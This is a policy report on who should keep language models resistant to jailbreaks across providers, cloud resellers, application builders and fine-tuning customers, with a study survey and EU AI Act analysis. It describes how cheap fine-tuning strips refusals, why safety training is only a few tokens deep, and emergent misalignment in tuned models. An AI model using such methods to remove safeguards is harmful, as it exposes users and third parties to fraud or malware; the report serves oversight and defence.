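# Who must keep an AI model resistant to jailbreaks: dividing the duty among model providers, cloud resellers, application builders and fine-tuning customers

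## The companies between a model and its users, and the safeguards each one controls

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, such as writing working malware or explaining how to get around a bank's money-laundering checks. Some jailbreaks are a single paragraph of role-play, while others take dozens of messages or a second program that tries thousands of wordings until one works. Companies that sell language models try to make them resist jailbreaks, and a law or contract may require them to. This report calls that requirement a robustness duty, meaning a duty to keep safeguards working when people try to defeat them.

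The duty to keep a model resistant to jailbreaks is hard to assign because several companies usually stand between the model and its users. One trains the model, another sells access to it, a third adapts it and builds a product, and a fourth deploys the product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines how such chains fit four regulatory regimes and concludes that no single company has a complete picture. The company that trained the model knows its limitations and failure modes, but not how people will use it. The company that deploys the product knows that use very well but may never hear about the failure modes.

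### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and it does this by changing those same weights. Anyone who copies the weights therefore gets the refusals too, and may alter them by training the model further. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Stanford HAI, a university institute, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to override many of a model's guardrails.

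The other common safeguards belong to the service around the weights. A system prompt is text that the builder of a product places ahead of every conversation, such as an instruction to answer only questions about contract law. The builder can rewrite it in a minute, but whether the model obeys it depends on the model's training, so a system prompt is a weak defence against an input that already defeats that training. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for customers who use Google's Gemini models, warns that motivated attackers may still succeed against both the model's built-in safety and system prompts.

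A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block or flag them, so it may still catch a jailbreak that gets past the main model's refusals. Google Cloud describes its adjustable filters as "robust against jailbreaks". That seems too strong, because Google Cloud acknowledges in the same guide that the filters may miss some harmful content, and they check only Gemini's responses, not the prompts.

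Account checks determine who may use the service. A cloud platform may ask for a business relationship, a stated purpose or a signed addendum before it gives a customer access to a powerful model. Misuse monitoring examines many requests over time, often after the model has answered them. Software flags suspicious patterns, people may read the flagged exchanges, and the platform can suspend the account. Monitoring can catch misuse that a classifier looking at one request cannot, such as a user splitting a harmful task into forty harmless-looking questions.

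The distinction between the weights and the service matters because fine-tuning changes only the weights. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, classified twenty ways of controlling models in use and found that fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, while controls on the platform can persist. Platform controls stop working, however, once people run the weights on their own machines. Ansari relied on published research and four vendors' documentation rather than attacks on live services, so the finding is good evidence about where each control sits but much weaker evidence about how well any of them works.

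### The companies in the chain

In this hypothetical example, company P trains a large language model, and C, a cloud platform, resells access to it. B fine-tunes the model on 10,000 legal documents (judgments, contracts and letters of advice) and sells the result as a legal assistant. D, a law firm, buys the assistant, and its lawyers use it every day.

P is the model provider and C is the cloud reseller. B is both the fine-tuning customer and the application builder. The fine-tuning service is the company that runs B's training job, which may be P or C.

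In the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the deployer is D, although people commonly say that B "deploys" the model and many writers call a company like B the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out the Act's three roles: the provider of a general-purpose model (P), the provider of an AI system (B), and the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority (D). Whether fine-tuning also makes B the provider of a new model is a separate legal question. Reed and colleagues find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the companies in the middle, calling a firm like D the "user". Both usages are defensible, but a contract that puts duties on "the deployer" without defining the word leaves unclear whether B or D has taken them on.

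Other schemes divide the companies differently. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, separates model providers, application providers and "orchestrated service providers", the last of which roughly match C. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), defines eight roles and describes a failure that fits the example well. An attacker gives a customer-service chatbot instructions that get past its guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. The framework divides responsibility among companies in the positions of P, C, B and D, all of which can have failed in the same incident. P is responsible for the base model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it, and C for keeping each customer's systems separate from the others', which limits the damage. B is responsible for checking inputs and limiting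 what the chatbot can reach, and D for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot can use, and having a plan for when things go wrong.

### Who can see, change or switch off each safeguard

Suppose B tunes P's model with C's fine-tuning service, on terms like those Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) publish for their clouds. Control of the safeguards then divides roughly as follows.

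| Safeguard | P, model provider | C, cloud reseller | B, application builder | D, law firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Shapes it in the original model; cannot see or repair B's tuned copy | Runs the tuning job and holds the tuned weights; can test the copy and refuse to release it | Changes it, on purpose or not, through its training data; can return to P's original | Sees only the answers |
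| System prompt | Neither sees nor sets it | Processes it with every request; may read it if monitoring flags the traffic | Writes, changes or deletes it | Usually cannot see it |
| Classifiers from P or C | Can supply its own with the model | Runs them and decides how far B may adjust them | Adjusts some thresholds; may need C's approval to switch a filter off | Sees blocked answers; cannot change the filters |
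| B's own filters | No control | No control | Builds them, changes them, can switch them off | Can ask for stricter settings |
| Account checks | Can set conditions for access to its model | Checks B and can suspend it | Checks D and can suspend it | Decides which staff get accounts |
| Misuse monitoring | Sees traffic only if C shares it | Flags, stores and reviews B's traffic | Can log the traffic of its own product | Can watch its own staff's use |

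Resale through a cloud tends to prevent the company that made the model (P) from monitoring it. Microsoft states that customers' prompts, outputs and training data on Azure, its cloud, are not available to OpenAI or to the other companies whose models it hosts in this way. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using other companies' models, runs those models in accounts that the Bedrock team owns, and AWS gives the model providers no access to those accounts.

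A model provider can still influence monitoring through its agreement with the cloud reseller. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some providers require human review of traffic as a condition of access to their models. AWS carries out the review itself and does not pass the content on, so the provider can require monitoring but cannot see what it finds. Bedrock customers who refuse the review cannot use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Fable 5.1. The limit on what the provider sees is set by contract, not technology. To use Claude Fable 5 through Google Cloud, customers must agree to share their data with Anthropic for misuse monitoring, which gives Anthropic a view of how they use the model that it does not get through Bedrock.

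Control over classifiers varies just as much, and so do the default settings. All Azure customers can adjust the severity at which the filters act, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn them partly or fully off, and Microsoft considers only customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme. Google Cloud has described two kinds of filter for Gemini. One blocks material such as child sexual abuse imagery and is always on. The other covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content, and is off until the customer sets it. A builder that changes no settings therefore has filters on Azure but lacks most of them on Google Cloud, where a duty that reads "B shall not disable the platform's filters" would mean little.

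Classifiers from two companies can also guard the same model. Google Cloud checks images sent to Claude for child sexual abuse material, and its *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* notes that this check is separate from the filters that ship with Anthropic's models. If a harmful answer gets through, knowing that a classifier failed is therefore not enough to tell which company's classifier it was.

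C can check B's account, but it has probably never heard of D, or of the trainee at D who spends an evening trying to break the assistant, because every request reaches C under B's account. Unless B attaches an identifier for each user, C can't tell which user sent a request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the customer responsible for what its end users enter, and if AWS finds a violation, it writes to the customer and can suspend the customer's access. Suspending B would cut off all of its clients, including D's rivals, for what one person did. Ansari sees a related difficulty in extending identity checks from model training to everyday use. A training run has one large, identifiable customer, whereas everyday use produces huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by software.

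### How the fine-tuning route moves control

B could have tuned the model somewhere else, and the choice of where to tune it determines who can carry out most of the duty to keep it resistant to jailbreaks.

| | P's fine-tuning service | C's fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees B's training data | P | C | B alone |
| Holds the tuned weights | P | C | B |
| Can test the tuned model before release | P and B | C and B | B |
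| Runs the platform's classifiers | P | C, with any that P supplies | Nobody, unless B installs some |
| Can see the assistant's traffic | P and B | C and B; P if C shares it | B |
| Can cut the assistant off from the model | P or B | C or B | B |

When a customer fine-tunes through P's own service, C is not involved. P knows the most about the original model, and it also sees the training data, holds the tuned copy and watches the traffic. This is probably the best of the three arrangements for oversight, because one company has both the knowledge and the control. But it is becoming harder to get from OpenAI, one of the largest providers, which closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers in May 2026 and, in July, to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so duties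 attached to them will last for some time.

With C's service, the cloud platform takes over the screening. Azure first checks the training data automatically and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft evaluates the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can release it. According to Microsoft, the service logs only whether the model is deployable. This protects B's confidential documents, but it also prevents P, or a court, from later using the log to work out how close the model came to the threshold. Once the model is running, the same filters apply to it as to an untuned one.

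When B downloads the model's weights, it controls nearly every safeguard in the table. B can do this only if P has published the weights or licensed a copy. P can attach conditions to the licence, but it cannot see whether B keeps them, and it cannot recall the file. C may still rent B the machines. When the cloud supplies only infrastructure, CoSAI gives the customer full accountability on all five of its layers, from business use down to the model. B may well install good classifiers of its own, but nobody else in the chain can make sure that they stay on.

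Published divisions of responsibility do not always follow these lines of control. CoSAI says each component should have exactly one accountable party. For fine-tuning, it names the model provider, with the application developer "responsible" and the cloud platform in support. If B tunes a model on C's service, P would then be accountable for a training job whose data it cannot see. But CoSAI's definition of a model provider also includes companies that significantly modify an existing model for distribution, and on that reading B is the provider of its own tuned copy. A contract based on CoSAI's table therefore has to state which reading it uses.

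A rule based on capacity gives a clearer answer. In the University of California, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) ask each company to take on the tasks for which it has the information and capability, or substantially more of them than others in the chain. Microsoft gives its own customers a simpler rule, that security responsibilities generally rest with whoever performs the task. Either rule points to B and C for a job run on C's service, and to B alone for downloaded weights. Barrett and colleagues also count the opportunity to develop a capability. Otherwise, a small builder like B could escape the duty to test by never learning how.

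### Five things a robustness duty can demand

"Keep the model resistant to jailbreaks" can mean at least five different obligations, and a company may be well placed to meet one but unable to meet another.

A duty can demand a result. The AI Act provision that Gardhouse and colleagues discuss, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness, among other qualities. No company can honestly promise that every jailbreak will fail, so a workable duty of this type needs a measurable standard. B might promise D that the legal assistant will refuse at least as many of 1,000 agreed attack prompts as P's untuned model does. Both sides can check whether B has kept that promise, but it doesn't cover attacks invented later.

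The duty can instead be to test, whatever the outcome. B would have to run the 1,000 prompts before release and after each new round of fine-tuning, and keep the scores. This duty fits the company that holds the tuned model, because P can test its original thoroughly and still know nothing about the copy that D's lawyers use.

A third demand, and the one most specific to chains, is to inform the next company. Reed and colleagues find four stages of governance across the regimes they studied: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, and correct what failed. A single organisation could go through all four without speaking to anyone outside, but companies in a chain need facts that other companies hold, and Reed and colleagues suspect that commercial confidentiality keeps those facts from being shared. P would have to tell C and B which attacks still work on the model. B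 would have to tell D, and ideally P, what it changed.

Monitoring use requires access to live traffic, which C and B have in the example but P may not. If a contract made P alone responsible for spotting misuse of the legal assistant, P would have no means of doing so under Azure's or Bedrock's terms.

The last demand is to respond when a safeguard fails. Suppose the trainee at D finds a wording that makes the assistant explain how to hide a client's assets from a court. D can close the trainee's account, and B can block the wording and tighten its system prompt within hours. C can suspend B, which is quick but cuts off all of B's clients. P can train a better version of the original model, but this does not change the copy that B has already fine-tuned. B has to fine-tune the new version on its 10,000 documents and test the result again, and the model it offers clients keeps the old weakness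 until then.

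## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety training

When a company fine-tunes a provider's model on 10,000 legal documents, the model may get better at law and worse at refusing harmful requests, even if none of the documents are harmful. The company would then be selling an assistant with weaker safeguards than the provider's original model, and might not know it.

### The 2023 experiments

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured how fine-tuning changes a model's refusals, and much of the later work builds on it. The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could tune through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Before and after tuning, each model answered 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven kinds of prohibited use, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to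 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5, the worst score.

The researchers tried three kinds of training data. The first was 10 to 100 openly harmful requests, each with an answer that complied. The second was ten examples with no openly harmful content, written to make the model more obedient. The third was ordinary public data of the sort a well-meaning customer might use. It came from Alpaca and Dolly, which are large collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, a similar collection about images.

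| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples written to increase obedience (highest rate across several lengths of training) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
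| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset, and kept it the same before and after tuning.

Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Doing the same to Llama took five updates to the weights. None of the harmful training examples appeared in the test, so the models were not just repeating answers they had learned. In a policy brief on the work, Stanford HAI infers that the tuning removed guardrails from behaviour the model was already capable of, rather than adding new behaviour.

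The rates for ordinary data are much lower, but they matter more for a company like B, which has no wish to weaken the model's safety training. Erosion was generally worse with a higher learning rate (which makes each update move the weights further) and with smaller batches of examples per update, so two customers with identical data could end up with quite different models. Protection against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently weakened more than protection in other categories. Fraud and economic harm are close to what a dishonest user might ask of a legal assistant.

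### Why refusals are easy to lose

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For a request x and a training answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce this sum:

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives each token, given the request and the tokens before it. Reducing the sum makes the training answers more likely. If B's data contains only helpful answers about law, the sum does not measure whether the model still refuses any requests, so an update that improves the legal answers can weaken refusals without raising the sum.

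*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests that fine-tuning weakens refusals so fast because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers compared its predictions at each token of a harmful answer with those of its base model, which had not had safety training. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers made the base model start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training.

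The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening tokens multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Safety training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then only has to raise that factor again. This happens quickly because the model assigns the opening tokens of such answers the lowest probability, which makes the updates largest there. In a 2024 experiment, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

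It is harder to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, since the data contains no harmful answers for the model to learn. One possibility is that the model loses the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using the numbers the model computes while processing them. They then applied the probe unchanged to that model's fine-tuned versions.

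At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer begins, harmful requests had drifted towards harmless ones. The probe kept a median of 38% of its original separation at that position where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% where they had not. The model therefore still contains the information that a request is harmful, but this information has less influence on how the answer starts. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the weaker refusals. The probe also lost some separation at the earlier position on requests from sources it had never seen, so the information there is not completely intact.

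Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reach a similar conclusion by intervening in the model. They copied the final layer's internal state, at the point where the answer begins, from a safe model into the fine-tuned version. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing, which is unsurprising because the final layer's state almost determines the first token by itself. Their repair experiment is more persuasive. After tuning on 100 harmless examples had broken a model's refusals, training on ten safety examples brought its rate of harmful answers back to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had lost the underlying distinction.

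The content of the training answers also matters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned a small Llama model twice on the same questions, once with the datasets' human-written answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Tuning on the model's own answers damaged its safety far less. The main cause of the damage therefore seems to be the gap between the training answers and what the model would have written anyway, rather than the mechanics of training. B's judgments and letters of advice probably differ a good deal from a chat model's usual style, which is why B wants to tune on them.

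### Harmless data on newer models

Fine-tuning also often weakens refusals in models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Cao and colleagues tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight such models, which have between 8 and 32 billion weights. They trained most versions on 1,600 harmless examples each. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 versions.

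That total depends heavily on which data the researchers included. Training on general instruction data, such as Alpaca, weakened refusals in 81 of 90 versions. Training on a narrow task (school mathematics or medical exam questions) weakened them in only 3 of 48, and all three were versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on mathematics. On this evidence, B would run a much larger risk by training the assistant to write all kinds of legal answers than by training it to label contract clauses.

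Other studies dispute that narrow tasks are safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the same mathematics dataset substantially weakened its refusals, although Cao and colleagues found almost no change in that model. *DataRx* (2026) challenges the view that well-meaning customers are unlikely to make a model harmful by tuning it for a specific task. It suggests that earlier studies may have looked reassuring because they used models with strong initial safety and low learning rates. That seems plausible, given how much settings mattered in 2023. A narrow task probably lowers the risk, but B could not rely on it.

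The training method also makes a large difference. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Guo and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples. Harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% with full fine-tuning but fell to 2.4% with LoRA. The protection weakened as the data grew, and after 5,000 examples the LoRA version gave harmful answers to 44.8% of requests. Full fine-tuning also lowered Llama's score on a general-knowledge test by almost 14 points, which a careful customer might notice. But Qwen2.5-7B lost fewer than five points on the same test while its harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

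The closest published case to B's may be *SafeCOMM* (2025), which covers models tuned on telecom data. A company might not think of such specialist material as risky. Llama-2 had the largest increase in harmful answers, from 5.0% to 36.7% on one set of harmful requests. Two other models had gone through continued pre-training, which is further training on raw text instead of questions and answers. Without safety-focused training afterwards, they gave harmful answers to more than 70% of the same requests. That figure would be more relevant if B trained the model on its documents as plain text.

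### Studies that found little or no erosion

Fine-tuning barely affected the safety of some models. In the 2024 experiments, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B on the same dialogue summaries. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's went from 1.8% to 2.0%, which is within the margin of error.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) chose their settings for good task performance, which is closer to what a customer would do. They tuned four small models with LoRA on five datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the fifth pass, when the model was usually best at its task, the two 8-billion-parameter models were on average about as safe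 as at the start. The researchers do not know why safety recovered. In the earlier study by Fraser and colleagues, from the same Canadian institute, compliance with harmful requests rose or stayed high as training went on.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. Fraser and colleagues counted answers that complied with a harmful request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that a classifier judged harmful. These measures can differ because a model can comply with a harmful request but give a useless or harmless answer. In the smallest model Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Results also depended on the choice of test requests. After tuning on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

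The classifier also made mistakes that exaggerated the damage. Models tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, with a single letter like "C", and the classifier marked many of these answers as unsafe. Such answers are a sign of a badly tuned model, but they contain no harmful information.

The most encouraging result comes from OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Fraser and colleagues used it to tune GPT-4o-mini on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, and on average the tuned versions complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. According to OpenAI's log, the service evaluated the tuned model against its usage policies before releasing it. The researchers infer that OpenAI had added safeguards, though they could not tell whether these acted during training or afterwards. This is good evidence that a fine-tuning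 service can prevent accidental damage to a model's safety training, at least with common datasets. However, the tuned model gave some kinds of abusive answers that the original did not.

The table shows how much results vary when models are fine-tuned only on harmless data. The studies used different requests and judges, so the before-and-after change within each row is more informative than comparisons between rows.

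| Study | Model and training | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca, OpenAI's service | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, dialogue summaries | 1.5% → 23.4% |
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | Gemma-1.1-7B, dialogue summaries | 1.8% → 2.0% |
| *SafeCOMM* | Llama-2, telecom data | 5.0% → 36.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning | 6.2% → 75.4% |
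| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% → 2.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,600 general instructions, LoRA | 0.7% → 34.0–59.0% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,600 mathematics or medical questions, LoRA | 0.7% → 0.3–1.4% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, LoRA | 5.1% → 6.9% |

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can produce different test results by chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each combination of model and data three times with a different random seed each time, which changes details such as the order of the examples. The results differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A good test result for one tuned copy is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if B uses the same documents and settings.

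These figures come mostly from small models, and the effect on the largest commercial models could be smaller or larger. Nearly all of them also measure how a model responds to plain harmful requests, with no attempt to trick it. If a model fails such a test, users can get harmful answers from it without a jailbreak. But fine-tuning may also make a model easier to jailbreak even if it still passes, and a company that has promised to keep the model robust would need to know that too.

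### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has little to do with refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models tuned to write insecure code went on to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated, innocent questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found that it was not specific to code. They trained the model on wrong answers to 6,000 generated user questions in each of several subjects. Wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

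This makes the quality of B's letters of advice a safety matter as well as a commercial one. However, the experiments used training sets of only bad answers, and a few outdated letters among thousands of sound ones are a much milder case. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, but artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same material did. This suggests that the format of B's data may matter as well as its content.

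Fine-tuning on harmless data may also make a model misaligned. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in misalignment research, describes models tuned on harmless preferences about either aesthetics or toilet humour. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 150 times, and a separate model judged the answers for coherence and alignment. Among the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after tuning on the aesthetic data and 4.5% after tuning on the toilet humour. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after tuning on deliberately flawed code.

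The effect is fragile, though. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, also reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across random seeds. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning its task, so stopping training earlier could often avoid it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor features of the training data strongly affected the results, and that an apparently quick cure depended largely on the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found that the two newest were the least susceptible, but newer models were not consistently better.

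Weakened refusals are probably the bigger concern for most customers, since the rates are often several times higher. But a test made up only of harmful requests would miss emergent misalignment, because the bad answers come in response to innocent questions. A contract could also fail to cover it. If B promises only to keep safeguards working against people who try to defeat them, B does not break that promise when an assistant gives malicious advice to a well-meaning lawyer.

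### The careless customer and the malicious one

The same fine-tuning service may serve both B and a customer who wants a model that will help with fraud. Both customers can end up with models whose refusals are weakened, but a duty that works on one customer may have no effect on the other.

B has little reason to notice the problem. It will test whether the assistant gives good legal answers, and those may improve while refusals get worse. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are unaware that they are releasing a less safe model. Checking the documents for harmful content does not help much, because ordinary data can also weaken refusals. P's test results for the original model do not help either, and may mislead B if it assumes they apply to its own copy.

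A careless customer can act on a warning, however. If P or C tells B that tuning often weakens refusals, B can choose a gentler method and test the result before selling it. But B may not control all the relevant settings. In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's service let the customer choose only the number of passes through the data. A service that sets the learning rate controls one of the known causes of accidental damage to safety training, so leaving the whole risk with B would be unfair.

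A malicious customer already knows that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and is paying for that effect. If this customer had to test the tuned model, they would only learn whether the attack had worked. The $0.20 cost of fine-tuning won't deter them either. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) showed that deliberate attacks through commercial fine-tuning services still worked on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The duty to stop such a customer has to fall on a company that can refuse the job, withhold the tuned model or cut off access. That company is the model provider or the cloud reseller, whichever runs the fine-tuning service. If the customer has downloaded the weights, nobody can hold this duty because no company can take any of those steps.

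Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones. The comparison is right about safety training but less so about the whole product, because the service's classifiers and monitoring can stay in place after fine-tuning.

The service may not be able to tell the two customers apart by looking only at their tuned models. In 2023, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples produced harmfulness rates of 80% to 92%. Fine-tuning on harmless data has since produced rates of 75% (Guo and colleagues) and up to 92% (Cao and colleagues). If C finds that B's legal assistant now complies with most harmful requests, C has good reason to hold the model back, whatever B intended. But C would need other evidence, such as the training data or the account's history, before treating B as an attacker.

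## Deciding who counts as the model provider under the EU AI Act

Suppose B's legal assistant answers harmful requests that P's original model refused. In the EU, who has to deal with this depends largely on who counts as the model provider, because the AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on that company and not on resellers, builders or deployers. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products.

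The Act puts the most capable models in a stricter class, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Every model provider must produce some documentation, but only providers in the stricter class must also assess and reduce the dangers their models pose. This duty is the closest the Act's model rules come to requiring resistance to jailbreaks.

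The Act defines "provider" but does not specify when a modified model becomes a new one. The main attempt to settle this is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the model rules based on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

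The Commission approved the guidelines in draft in July 2025 and reportedly adopted them formally in November 2025 as C(2025) 7719. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no revision as of May 2026. Several cross-references in the July text are off by three paragraphs. They place the one-third rule, explained below, in paragraph 60, but it is in paragraph 63. Anyone who cites a paragraph should therefore check it against the adopted text.

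### Developing a model and placing it on the market

Under Article 3(3) of the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the Union (Article 3(9)), and making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity (Article 3(10)).

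How a company supplies a model hardly affects whether the model counts as placed on the market. Recital 97 (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles) lists software libraries, downloads, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model running elsewhere. The Commission adds cloud services, copies on a customer's own machines, chatbots and mobile apps. A company can also place a model on the market without supplying it to anyone, by using it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights.

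P is the provider because it trained the model and sells it under its own name through C's cloud. P would also be the provider if it had paid a contractor to do the training. If P were a Californian company, it would still be the provider but would have to appoint a representative in the EU. C does not become the provider by offering the model on its cloud. In the Commission's closest example, a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository and remains the provider. Resale differs somewhat from hosting, but C neither developed P's model nor ordered its development.

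Who counts as the provider is less clear when a company puts its own name on someone else's model. Suppose B did no fine-tuning and sold P's model to D as "B-GPT". Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that this would make B the provider, by analogy with Article 25 of the Act, under which a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system takes on the provider's duties. They think B would not become the provider if it used an invented name such as "UnicornGPT", but an invented name can be a trademark too. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), sees a similar exception for modified models that a customer releases under its own name.

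Another law firm, CMS, disagrees. Its *General-purpose AI models* says that a company that fine-tunes a model modestly and sells a chatbot under its own brand is the provider of the chatbot but not of the model. This reading fits the guidelines better. The Commission treats the model's supplier as its provider and the company that built a product on it as the provider of an AI system, and does not mention an exception for branding. B can easily reduce the remaining doubt by stating in its product documents that the underlying model is P's.

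### Models whose developers exclude the EU

P might have supplied its model only outside the EU, for example to B's office in Toronto. If B then sells the legal assistant to a law firm in Lyon, the Commission considers the model to have reached the EU market along with the assistant, and P is still the model provider.

P can avoid this by excluding the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in other companies' products for that market. If B sells the assistant in Lyon anyway, B becomes the provider of P's model. The guidelines give no sample wording for the exclusion. A ban on offering products in the EU that are built on the model would probably be clear enough, but a remark that P designed the service for North American customers probably would not.

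A company that becomes a provider through fine-tuning owes some duties only for its own changes, but the Commission sets no such limit for a company that brings an excluded model into the EU. In that case, B would have to document the training of a model it did not train. If the model had systemic risk, B would also have to assess and reduce that risk, perhaps with no more access to the model than any other customer. B should therefore read P's licence before calculating how much computing its fine-tuning will use.

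### The one-third rule

According to recital 97, companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". The Commission calls anyone who changes a model a downstream modifier, unless they are the original provider or acting on that provider's behalf. B's fine-tuning might create a new model, but P's later training does not, because the Commission treats that training as part of the same model's life.

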